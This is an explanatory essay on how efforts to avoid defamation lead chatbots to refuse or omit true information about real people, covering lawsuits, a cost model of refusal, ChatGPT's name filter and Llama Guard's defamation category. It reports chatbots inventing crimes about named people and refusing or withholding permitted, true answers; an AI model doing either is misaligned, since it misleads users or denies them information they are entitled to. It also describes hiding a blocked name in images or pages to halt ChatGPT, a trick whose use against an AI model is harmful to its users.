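# Over-refusal about real people as a side effect of avoiding defamation

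## What defamation is, and what counts as over-refusal

Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person, communicated to someone else, that damages the person's reputation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may produce defamation when, for example, a user asks about a local politician and the model invents a crime. Over-refusal is when a model declines a request that it could have answered truthfully and without unjustified harm, such as a question about a conviction that stands in a court record. Developers have good reason to prevent defamation, but some of their safeguards may also keep true answers from users.

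Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, has been affected by both defamation and over-refusal. Years earlier, he had helped expose an international bribery scandal. *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reported that ChatGPT falsely said Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and been sentenced to prison. Later, the chatbot stopped replying when his name came up. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, traced this to a hard-coded filter on ChatGPT's output. The filter blocked the fact that Hood was the whistleblower along with the false claim. Few published examples show a chatbot refusing to state a particular fact from court records to avoid defamation, and Hood's is the closest well-documented case.

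Suppose public documents show that an ethics board fined a town's mayor in 2019, that prosecutors charged the mayor with bribery in 2021, and that a court acquitted the mayor in 2022. A user asks a chatbot whether the mayor has ever been in trouble over corruption.

### The elements of defamation and the defence of truth

In the United States a plaintiff typically has to prove four things. EFF's *Defamation*, a legal guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, takes them from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs:

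- a false and defamatory statement about another person;
- publication of the statement to a third party, without a legal privilege that protects it;
- fault on the publisher's part, meaning at least negligence;
- either "special harm" that the publication caused, or a statement of a type that the law lets people sue over without proof of such harm.

In defamation law, "publication" requires only that a statement reach someone other than the person it is about. A chatbot's reply to one voter could qualify, if courts treat such a reply as publication by the developer. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) found no case law in Britain, the United States or the European Union that directly settled that question.

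Justia's *Defamation Law* describes truth as a complete and absolute defence, however much damage the statement does. If an ethics board did fine the mayor in 2019, the mayor has no case against someone who says so, even if the statement loses the mayor an election. Not every detail has to be right. The *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) set out the English test, under which a defendant has to establish the substantial truth of the "sting" of the libel, meaning the damaging point that a reader takes away. A reply that put the fine in 2018 would still get the sting right, but a reply that said the mayor was convicted of bribery would carry a different, false sting.

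### Repeating an accusation, and reporting an official record

Attribution offers less protection than many people expect. Suppose a local blog claims that the mayor took kickbacks, and a chatbot repeats this, adding "according to a local blog". The blog did make the claim, but under English law's long-standing "repetition rule", a defendant cannot escape liability by proving that the words merely repeated what someone else had said. American law generally starts from a similar rule. A person who republishes a defamatory statement is as liable as the original defamer, according to the encyclopedia of The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University.

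Under the repetition rule alone, mentioning the mayor's 2021 bribery charge would be risky, because the court acquitted the mayor and a newspaper that repeated the accusation would be unlikely to prove it true. American states address this through the fair report privilege, which protects an accurate and complete report, or a fair abridgement, of an official action or proceeding on a matter of public concern. Courts compare the report with the official document, not with the underlying events, as the law firm Brooks Pierce's *New Jersey Court Narrows Fair Report Privilege* explains. The sentence "prosecutors charged the mayor with bribery in 2021" matches the charging document, so it stays protected even though the prosecution failed. The writer must make clear that the document is the source. The Digital Media Law Project's *Fair Report Privilege* notes that the writer then doesn't have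 to prove everything in government papers before reporting it.

A small error does not necessarily forfeit the privilege. Under California's model jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 1724. Fair and True Reporting Privilege*, a report can contain a slight inaccuracy if it leaves the reader with the same impression as the truth would. The First Amendment Coalition's *Can a Newspaper Be Held Liable For How it Described Court Documents* (2020) responds to a newspaper that had described a man as "convicted"; he objected that he had pleaded guilty and so was never convicted. Under California's standard, that difference seems too minor to matter. Calling the acquitted mayor "convicted", however, would contradict the record. Leaving out the acquittal would also be a problem, because an account that stops in 2021 is hard to defend as complete or as a fair abridgement.

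The privilege varies considerably in strength between states, and some do not recognise it. It first covered statements in open court and later spread to council meetings and police blotters, but in *Burke v. Sparta Newspapers* (2019) the Tennessee Supreme Court would not extend it to a one-to-one telephone call between a reporter and a police officer who handled public information. It is also uncertain whether chatbot developers can use the privilege, since it developed around journalists. Binns and Edwards suggest only that qualified privilege, the related English protection, might help them.

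### Actual malice and public figures

American law gives speakers further protection when the plaintiff is a public official or another public figure, meaning a person whose office, fame or part in a public controversy makes their conduct a matter of public interest. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). L. B. Sullivan, the commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued the newspaper over an advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters and won. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that a public official can recover damages for a defamatory falsehood about official conduct only by proving "actual malice". This means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require spite.

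Alabama already allowed truth as a defence, but the Court explained why this was not enough. Critics who have to prove every factual assertion in court may withhold statements that they believe, and that are in fact true, because they doubt they can prove them or fear the expense of doing so. Such speakers "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". The Court drew on an earlier case about a bookseller whom the state could punish for stocking obscene books he had never read. He would sell only books he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books along with unlawful ones. This is very close to the worry about over-refusal, though the Court was describing people who fear a judgment. It would take evidence to show whether companies that build chatbots behave in the same way.

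The standard still stands, though it has critics on the present Court. On June 29, 2026 the justices declined to hear the law professor Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN, which had offered a chance to revisit *Sullivan*. Only Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented, according to Quinn's *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*. Four months later a federal judge applied the standard in dismissing President Trump's suit against *The Wall Street Journal* over an article about a birthday letter to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump had called the letter a fake. *Amidst election noise, some good news for the First Amendment* (Edmondson, 2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that if a denial were enough, any public figure could block unfavourable reporting by issuing one. Trump has appealed. The reasoning matters for chatbots because public figures often deny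 things that reporters have documented. A chatbot's answer should include the denial, but a denial alone does not justify withholding the rest.

England and Wales have no actual malice rule. Binns and Edwards describe English libel as strict liability, in which the claimant need not show intention, and under the *Defamation Act 2013* (2013) the defendant has to show that the statement is substantially true. The Act gives speakers other protections. A claimant has to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to reputation. A defendant can also succeed by showing that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that they reasonably believed publishing it served that interest. The statutory privilege covers a fair and accurate summary of a document that a court anywhere in the world has made available. Parliament was correcting common-law rules that, according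 to the judge Lord Sumption, people saw as unduly favouring reputation over free expression (quoted in Wilson, Campbell and colleagues, *Defamation Act 2013*, 2024). The invented mayor's record, told in full and with its sources, should be safe to report in either country.

### How a model comes to accuse someone falsely

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A language model writes by repeatedly adding a small piece of text that is likely to follow what came before, and this basic process doesn't check the sentence against court records. Something like this probably happened in Hood's case, although the precise cause is not public. Coverage of the scandal would have put his name near words like "bribery", "guilty" and "prison", because the articles concerned other people's crimes. A model that has learned which words occur together much more firmly than who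 did what can end a sentence about the whistleblower with someone else's verdict. A model could make the same error about the invented mayor, because stories in which prosecutors charge a politician often end in a conviction, which makes "convicted" a likely next word.

A different mistake occurs when a chatbot confuses people who share a name. Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine, which was using ChatGPT, confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes the result, which stated that the technologist had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and received eighteen years in prison. This was true of the convicted man but defamatory when applied to the technologist. Haynes Boone also imagines a reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player and gets a namesake's arrest for drunk driving. These errors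 are hard to catch because a user who checks the claim will find a real arrest or conviction and has to notice that it belongs to someone else.

Sometimes a chatbot makes a false accusation that a shared name can't explain. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, it said the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the group. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

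### The possible replies, and who pays for them

A chatbot that receives the question about the mayor's record can respond in several ways, and the cost falls on different people.

| Reply | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | "An ethics board fined the mayor in 2019. Prosecutors charged the mayor with bribery in 2021, and a court acquitted the mayor in 2022." | The mayor, to the extent that the truth is unflattering |
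| False answer | "The mayor went to prison for bribery in 2022." | The mayor, and users who believe it; the developer, if the mayor sues and wins |
| Omission | "Prosecutors charged the mayor with bribery in 2021." | The mayor, who loses the benefit of the acquittal, and users, who come away misled |
| Abstention | "I don't have reliable information about this mayor's record." | The user, who has to look elsewhere |
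| Refusal | "I can't discuss allegations about real people." | The user, and sometimes the mayor |

The person a false answer describes has to discover it first and then pay to have it put right. Hood never took his claim to trial. He told The Courier, in *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, that a case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, which he could not afford, and that otherwise he would happily have made it a test case.

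A refusal is safer for the developer because it contains no statement about the mayor that could be false. The voter who asked learns nothing about the fine. The refusal may also harm the mayor, because if someone has heard a rumour of bribery and the chatbot will not discuss it, they do not find out about the acquittal and may assume the worst.

Omission is harder to notice than refusal because every sentence in the reply can be true. It can also harm either the person described or the public. If a mayor was acquitted of a charge but fined for an ethics violation, a reply that mentions the charge without the acquittal is unfair to the mayor, and one that mentions only the acquittal hides the fine from voters.

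A model should abstain when it lacks the information to answer or isn't confident enough in it. For example, training data contains little about small-town officials, so a model without access to the records would be guessing. But "I don't have reliable information" is an evasion when the model could have supported an answer. Because the reply reads the same in both cases, telling them apart requires finding out what the model could have answered, for instance by asking about the same fact in another way.

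Not every refusal is an over-refusal. Answering a request to dig up a private citizen's decades-old arrest may do unjustified harm even if the answer is true. The mayor's record is an easier case because it concerns conduct in or around public office and comes from official documents.

A clear over-refusal about a public figure may have nothing to do with defamation. In March 2025, a writer for the technology site Android Authority asked Google's Gemini who the presidents of various countries were, including the United States and Germany, and Gemini would not answer. Naming a sitting president damages nobody's reputation, so the cause was probably a general restriction on political topics. A count of refused questions about politicians would therefore mix refusals caused by such restrictions with any caused by avoiding defamation.

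## Why the risk of lawsuits favours silence

A false answer about a real person can lead to a lawsuit against the developer, while a refusal almost never does. This gives developers a reason to prefer refusals, but the strength of that reason depends on how the lawsuits turn out. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of five disputes over invented accusations, found that no court had awarded damages in any of them by November 15. The outlet sells reputation services and may have missed a ruling, but Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's briefing from earlier in the year, also concluded that early results favoured developers.

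### Walters v. OpenAI

The fullest ruling so far came in the case of Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely described as an accused embezzler. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains how the falsehood arose. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the whole document, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after several more attempts it produced a summary in which Walters had embezzled from the Second Amendment Foundation as its treasurer. Riehl already had a copy of the complaint, and within about ninety minutes he knew the summary was wrong.

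In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told him it could not read the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that the chatbot made things up.

Second, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was at fault. He did not show what a careful publisher in its place would have done, or rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to make mistakes. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. The court also classed Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, which is harder than proving negligence.

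Third, Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can seek punitive damages.

報新聞 found no report of an appeal. The ruling leaves much undecided, because the only person who read the false answer was a journalist who didn't believe it. Inforrm, a British media law blog, expects harder cases when more people see a false answer and rely on it. It also doubts that, as chatbots improve, judges will keep assuming that users distrust them.

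### Cases that ended early, and one with lost customers

Two other American disputes closed without a ruling on whether the developer was liable. Jeffery Battle, the technologist whom Bing confused with a convicted terrorist, sued Microsoft in 2023. In October 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel, the court sent the dispute to arbitration, which is private and may never produce a public decision.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he took part in the riot at the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021. The two sides settled that August. Meta took Starbuck on as an adviser on political bias and hallucination, according to 報新聞, and neither side disclosed a settlement amount.

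In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that some former customers said they cancelled because they had searched on Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, and claims at least $110 million in damages.

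No court has yet decided whether Google is liable to Wolf River. Google moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had acted too late, as Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reports. There appears to be no later ruling. If the case goes to trial, the argument that worked for OpenAI may help Google less, since Wolf River's customers apparently believed what they read and acted on it.

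### Starbuck v. Google and Keene v. Google

In October 2025 Starbuck also sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools. The statements included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been convicted of assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. Her opinion, Adams (2026), *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, decides only that Starbuck could conceivably win, because Delaware requires very little of a plaintiff at this stage.

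Google relied heavily on the Walters ruling. Adams answered that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence of the warnings Riehl saw, while she had no record of what warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

The dispute over actual malice matters most for developers' incentives. Starbuck had complained on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 statements dates from August 14. Adams, who had not seen the letters, reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, who might then have done nothing. If Starbuck can prove that, it would be evidence of actual malice, but nobody has proved it yet.

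Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weaker. He relies on Google's chatbot for the claims that 2,843,917 people received falsehoods about him and that Google deliberately built in a bias against people like him. Adams would not rule this out before the parties exchange evidence. The law professor Eugene Volokh, on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), called such "admissions" red herrings, since a chatbot's statements are not evidence of what happened. He took more seriously the allegation that Google continued after its staff and lawyers knew about the problem.

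James Keene, a former FBI operative, also alleges that Google made false statements about him after he had notified it of the problem. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports his claim that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The error probably came from Keene's best-known work, in which he befriended a suspected serial killer in prison. Keene says that he complained within days and Google apologised privately, but that new false statements appeared as late as September 2026. That month a federal judge let part of his case proceed. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, and as of the next day Bot Mutiny had found no response from Google.

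Keene's case also shows why a developer might withhold more than it needs to. Besides the murder claims, he objects to summaries that call him a "kingpin" and mention a weapons conspiracy. He says he never sold guns and never faced a weapons charge. But he did go to prison on a drug charge, which he has described in a memoir. An accurate answer would have to include the drug conviction and leave out the weapons allegation. A developer that has already received several complaints from Keene may find it easier to remove any mention of crime.

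### Rulings and complaints in Europe

A Munich court has gone further than any of these American courts. On May 28, 2026, it granted an interim injunction over an AI Overview that had falsely tied a publisher to subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The overview had mixed up information about the publisher with information about other companies that were dubious. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this argument because readers could understand the summary on its own and saw no sign that it was unreliable (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

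According to the editors' headnotes to LG München I (2026), an overview is the search company's own content. Google therefore cannot use the protections that European law gives hosts and search engines for other people's material. The court ordered it to stop spreading the claims, and Google said it would appeal. German law generally allows such an order without proof of negligence, so a company's efforts to reduce errors would not be a defence, unlike in Georgia. Google could comply by correcting the summary or showing none for searches about the publisher.

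People can also complain under data protection law, which does not require proof of damage to their reputation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, and it included true details about his family and home town. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which requires personal data to be accurate. The group asked the authority to fine OpenAI and make it delete the output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT had started searching the web and no longer repeated the story.

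An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, is more directly relevant to over-refusal. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date inside the model, and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person. If that was accurate, OpenAI could stop a small error only by withholding all the true information too.

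### When a refusal is the cheaper choice

A simple calculation shows how these pressures could lead to over-refusal. Suppose a model has an answer ready about a named person, and the answer contains a damaging claim. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is true, *b* the value of a true answer, *L* the loss from a false and damaging one, and *c* the cost of refusing. Answering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and refusing is worth −*c*. Answering is therefore the better choice when

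*p* > (*L* − *c*) / (*L* + *b*)

If *b* = 1 and *L* = 20, one false accusation does as much harm as twenty true answers do good. If refusing does no harm, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. If refusing does 5 units of harm, the threshold falls to 15/21, or about 0.71. These numbers are illustrative, but with any values, the more harm a refusal does, the less certain a model should have to be before it answers.

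The user bears most of the harm from a refusal, like the voter who asked about the mayor in the earlier example. The developer loses little unless the voter switches to another product. A developer that bears *L* but not *c* will therefore set its threshold at 0.95, although 0.71 would be better for everyone taken together.

Suppose the model is 85 percent sure of its answer about the mayor. If we count everyone's losses, answering is worth 0.85 − 3 = −2.15 and refusing is worth −5, so the model should answer. The developer values a refusal at zero, which is higher than −2.15, so it prefers to refuse. With these numbers, every refusal at a confidence between 0.71 and 0.95 is an over-refusal. Below 0.71, refusing is right even after counting the user's loss.

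The result changes if the developer doesn't bear the full loss either. Most people whom a chatbot defames will never find out, and few of those who do will sue. Suppose the developer expects to pay only 2 of the 20, on average. Its threshold is then 2/3, which is lower than 0.71, so it will answer too often. In this example, the two errors cancel out when the developer expects to bear 2.5, or one-eighth of the loss. If it expects to bear more, it will refuse too often, and if less, not often enough. The formula alone can't tell us whether real developers expect to bear more or less than this share, but the court record so far suggests that their expected legal costs for an ordinary answer may be quite low.

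Once Starbuck or Keene had complained to Google, another false statement about him could become evidence of actual malice. A complaint therefore sharply raises the expected loss from answering questions about the person who made it, but not about anyone else. Legal pressure is thus likely to cause the most silence about people who have complained. Some of them will be victims of real errors, like Brian Hood, whose name OpenAI later blocked. Others may want to hide a true record, and a developer that blocks names on request would help them too.

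A developer can also avoid the loss by making the model check court records or news reports before it answers. Suppose this raises the model's confidence about the mayor from 0.85 to 0.98. A checked answer is then worth 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58, before subtracting the cost of the check. A developer that can refuse without losing anything will pay at most 0.58 for the check. If it also bore the user's loss from a refusal, it would pay up to 2.73, the difference between 0.58 and −2.15. So a developer that ignores its users' losses from refusals has less reason to make its answers more accurate.

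### Chilling effects and collateral censorship

Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) gives a general theory of the chilling effect, the self-censorship that worried the Court in *Sullivan*. It traces the effect to the expense of trials and the risk that courts make mistakes. Schauer separated this from the deterrence of speech that the law means to prevent, which is harmless or even desirable. He thought it generally worse to punish protected speech by mistake than to let some unprotected speech go unpunished, and concluded that legal rules should favour the speaker, as the actual malice rule does.

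The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. A chilling effect typically silences a journalist who has good reason to believe a story but fears it will be hard to prove. A model often has no good basis for its claim, and its silence is then the kind of deterrence Schauer considered harmless. His worry applies when the model has the facts, such as an ethics ruling its search tool has just found, but withholds them.

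Collateral censorship is a closer match in some ways. In *Free Speech and Hostile Environments* (1999), Jack Balkin used the term for what happens when the state makes one private party liable for another's speech and the first party can block it. An internet provider that could be sued over a customer's post has little reason to defend the post, so it may delete anything doubtful. Felix Wu's *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011) traces the problem to incentives. The original speaker gains from the speech in ways the intermediary does not, so the same liability makes the intermediary suppress more.

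In the Munich court's view, the summary is the developer's own content, so the developer isn't an intermediary. That would make it more like a newspaper, which the law already holds responsible for its reporters' work. But a newspaper gains readers and standing from a story about a corrupt mayor, while a chatbot developer gains almost nothing from answering one voter's question. Wu's point about incentives may therefore apply to developers even if the words are their own. Silence is also harder to notice in a chatbot. A person whose post disappears from a website can protest, but a user who gets a refusal may not know there was anything to learn.

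Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, but whether it covers text that a chatbot composes is disputed. Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled, while Volokh and Bambauer (2026), discussing the Starbuck case, argue that the law does not protect AI-generated content. If they are right, AI developers have more reason than websites to fear lawsuits over statements about real people.

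### Where the liability should fall

Volokh made the case for liability in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), arguing that a general warning about errors should not excuse a false accusation, since people use these products to get facts. He relied heavily on notice, reasoning that a company starts to look reckless if it learns that its model is falsely accusing a particular person of a particular crime and lets it continue. Private individuals need to prove only negligence, so he also considered whether a company had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as checking that a quotation exists.

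This would limit the duty to specific falsehoods, so it would deter less true speech than liability for every error. But the effect depends heavily on what counts as an adequate response to a complaint. Google argued in the Starbuck case that Starbuck should have said how Google could have fixed the problem, and Adams found no binding authority that required this. A plaintiff who wants the false statements to stop may be satisfied whether the company corrects the answer or blocks the name, but users would be much better off with the correction.

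Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley also reject blanket immunity in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They see many obstacles to holding developers liable under current American law and show that the outcome can depend on technical details, such as whether a system quotes a source or composes new text. They therefore urge courts to consider which designs a ruling would encourage. This matters for refusals because a court that asks only whether a developer prevented a false statement will treat a refusal and an accurate, sourced answer as equally good.

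Mike Masnick, who runs the technology policy blog Techdirt, thinks a chatbot is a tool known to make mistakes, and that users who publish its output without checking it should be responsible for the damage. This approach fits Riehl's case well, because he checked the summary before relying on it, and it would remove most of the legal pressure on developers to refuse. But it doesn't suit Wolf River's case. The company says customers cancelled their contracts after reading a false summary, so the damage was done before anyone republished it. It would be odd to hold those customers responsible, and Wolf River would have nobody to sue.

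A reasonable compromise would hold developers responsible for specific falsehoods that they have been told about and could have corrected, without expecting them to impose a blanket block. That would keep some protection for people like Holmen and Wolf River. Developers would still have some incentive to refuse, because a block may be cheaper than a correction.

### Whether liability causes silence in practice

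The Walters ruling is the best available test of the claim that liability leads to silence, and it gives that claim only limited support. The court credited OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users, not any refusal to discuss people. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the decision therefore encourages developers to warn users clearly and invest in accuracy. On this reading, a developer that takes reasonable care can keep answering questions about public figures.

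*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, also quotes the judge's warning that under Walters's theory, a company could not operate a model like ChatGPT at all without facing liability for its mistakes. Her concern is close to the one behind *Sullivan*.

The protection may help smaller companies less. Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI largely sets the industry standard that the court measured it against, so it will probably always meet that standard, while a developer with fewer resources may not. For such a developer, refusing is much cheaper than running an industry-leading programme to reduce errors. Winning is also expensive. According to the same post, the defence had at least six lawyers from three firms, even though the plaintiff admitted that he had suffered no harm. Under Schauer's theory, fear of the cost of going to court can deter speakers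 even if they would win.

None of this proves that lawsuits have made chatbots more reluctant to discuss public figures in general. No court found that in these cases, and developers may restrict answers about people for other reasons, including privacy and political neutrality. Better evidence would be that the same chatbot refuses more often in Germany than in the United States, or that it becomes more cautious about a person soon after that person complains, as we should expect if liability drives refusals. Hood's case fits the second prediction, but it concerns only one name.

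## Name filters and safety classifiers

At least six names, including Brian Hood's, made ChatGPT stop mid-reply. OpenAI used a name filter, software outside the model that stops a reply when a listed name appears. Developers can also use safety classifiers, separate models that label prompts or replies by type of harm and can block them. Neither safeguard normally checks whether a statement about a person is true.

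### The blocked names

In spring 2023 Hood gave OpenAI 28 days to deal with ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), by Benj Edwards, reports that OpenAI agreed that April to filter out the false statements. About a month after Hood's threat, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT failed completely when given his name. OpenAI did not answer Edwards's questions about the names, so the only evidence that the complaint led to the block is the timing and the agreement Edwards describes, and the evidence for the other names is weaker.

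Those names became publicly known in late November 2024, after Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that ChatGPT also could not write the names of two law professors, and users soon found more such names.

| Name | What is known | Likely or suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | He threatened to sue, and the block appeared soon afterwards | Defamation complaint |
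| Jonathan Turley, law professor | He complained publicly about an invented harassment claim but never sued | Defamation complaint, unconfirmed |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | He posted about using European privacy law to delete his data from ChatGPT | Deletion request, unconfirmed |
| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | He says he never asked for a block and doesn't know why there was one | Unknown |
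| David Faber, CNBC anchor | Nothing that explains the block | Deletion request, a guess by Techdirt |
| David Mayer, a name many people share | OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake | Error in a privacy tool |

In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley writes that the chatbot invented a harassment claim from a trip to Alaska with law students and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. He had never taken the trip or taught at the university ChatGPT named. He assumed OpenAI would correct the mistake, but for more than a year people who asked ChatGPT about him got an error message.

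Turley thinks the common factor among the blocked people is that ChatGPT told false stories about them. That is plausible for him and Hood, but nobody seems to have reported such a story about Zittrain or Faber. For years, the best-known David Mayer, a theatre historian who died in 2023, was confused with a Chechen rebel who had used his name as an alias. That confusion came from a terror watch list, and OpenAI would not say whether it was related to the block, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024).

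Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected to Edwards's claim to "know why" ChatGPT stopped at these names, since Edwards offered little beyond the speculation already circulating. Edwards replied in the comments that the names were on a filter that dated from the settlement with Hood and was meant to prevent false statements about people. He added that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this.

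Edwards makes a good case for the mechanism, and Masnick also believed that OpenAI had hard-coded Hood's name to get rid of a legal threat. But names can be on the same list for different reasons, and Edwards writes only that complaints "likely" explain the others. OpenAI's silence proves little, because it told The New York Times that it does not comment on individual cases. When it did explain a block, in Mayer's case, it cited privacy. Privacy and defamation concerns can overlap, as in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's data protection complaint over an invented crime.

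Edwards also tried the name of Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time, and ChatGPT responded normally. Turley's name was blocked although he had never sued. A lawsuit was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a name to be blocked.

### How a name filter works

From the outside, ChatGPT's filter appears to have worked like this:

1. The user sends a prompt, and the model starts to write a reply.
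2. Before the reply reaches the user, separate software compares it with a list of names.
3. If it finds a match, the software cuts off the reply, shows an error such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ends the chat.

One trick that 404 Media describes fits this account well. Users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The prompt did not contain the name in its normal order, but a correct reply would have, and the chat ended with the usual error.

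The comparison in step 2 does not consider what the reply says about the person. "Brian Hood exposed a bribery scandal" and "Brian Hood went to prison for bribery" contain the same name, so the filter stops both. Within the app, it blocks every true answer that uses the name along with every false accusation that does. A filter of this kind would presumably still let through a false claim that "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" went to prison, although local readers would know who that was.

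The filter also doesn't distinguish between people with the same name. Edwards gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. ChatGPT would have failed at the task because the filter blocked that name for reasons unrelated to the student.

The blocked names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. The filter was part of the ChatGPT app and did not change the underlying model. Another company's chatbot, built on the same model, could therefore still have repeated the bribery story about Hood or correctly described him as the whistleblower.

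A chatbot's own explanation of a block is poor evidence of its cause. When The New York Times asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to say Mayer's name, it replied that it could normally mention any name. The model probably had no access to the list of blocked names, so its answer could only be a guess.

A listed name can also stop ChatGPT from processing a document that is mostly about something else. If the model reads a web page and repeats a listed name in its summary, the filter ends the chat. Edwards expected this to happen with his own article, and warned that website owners could add a listed name on purpose to stop ChatGPT from processing their pages. He did not report testing this on a web page, but Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, had hidden "David Mayer" in faint lettering in an image of a maths equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Similarly,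 a resident who asked for a summary of council minutes might get an error because Hood had attended the meeting.

OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer in early December 2024, within days of the first press coverage. The other five names still caused errors when Edwards published his list. The latest evidence of these blocks seems to be an April 2025 article by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, which suggests that Turley's name was still blocked. OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether it removed the other blocks, so it is unclear whether any remain.

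### Classifiers with a defamation category

A safety classifier can cover people who aren't on any list. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024 for developers to run alongside its chatbots, is a language model that labels a prompt or reply "safe" or "unsafe". If the label is "unsafe", it adds a category code, such as S5 for defamation. Developers can also set how high the probability of the "unsafe" label must be before the system blocks anything.

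Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the documentation for the main version of the Llama Guard 3 classifier, defines defamation as responses that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". Meta took its categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The MLCommons definition, as the AI Alliance reproduces it, is nearly identical. Meta's *Llama Guard 3* includes the instructions that the classifier receives with each conversation, which specify "a real, living person".

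A classifier that could apply this definition perfectly would never block a true statement. It would also let through some statements that the law might punish. For example, an accusation that nobody can prove or disprove is not verifiably false, but an English court could still hold the speaker liable because the speaker has to prove it true.

Llama Guard relies on the text of the conversation and what it learned in training, and it can't check court records. Suppose a chatbot writes that prosecutors charged a town's mayor with bribery in 2021. This is true of the fictional mayor from the earlier example, but the same sentence may be false when it is about the mayor of the next town. For a president, a classifier's training data may have included enough information to tell a real charge from a false one. For a small-town mayor, the classifier probably has only the wording to go on, such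 as a name close to the word "bribery".

Meta's documentation warns that defamation is one of the categories that may require "factual, up-to-date knowledge", and recommends more complex systems where accuracy in those categories is very important. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), which describes a much smaller version of the classifier for cheaper devices, repeats the warning.

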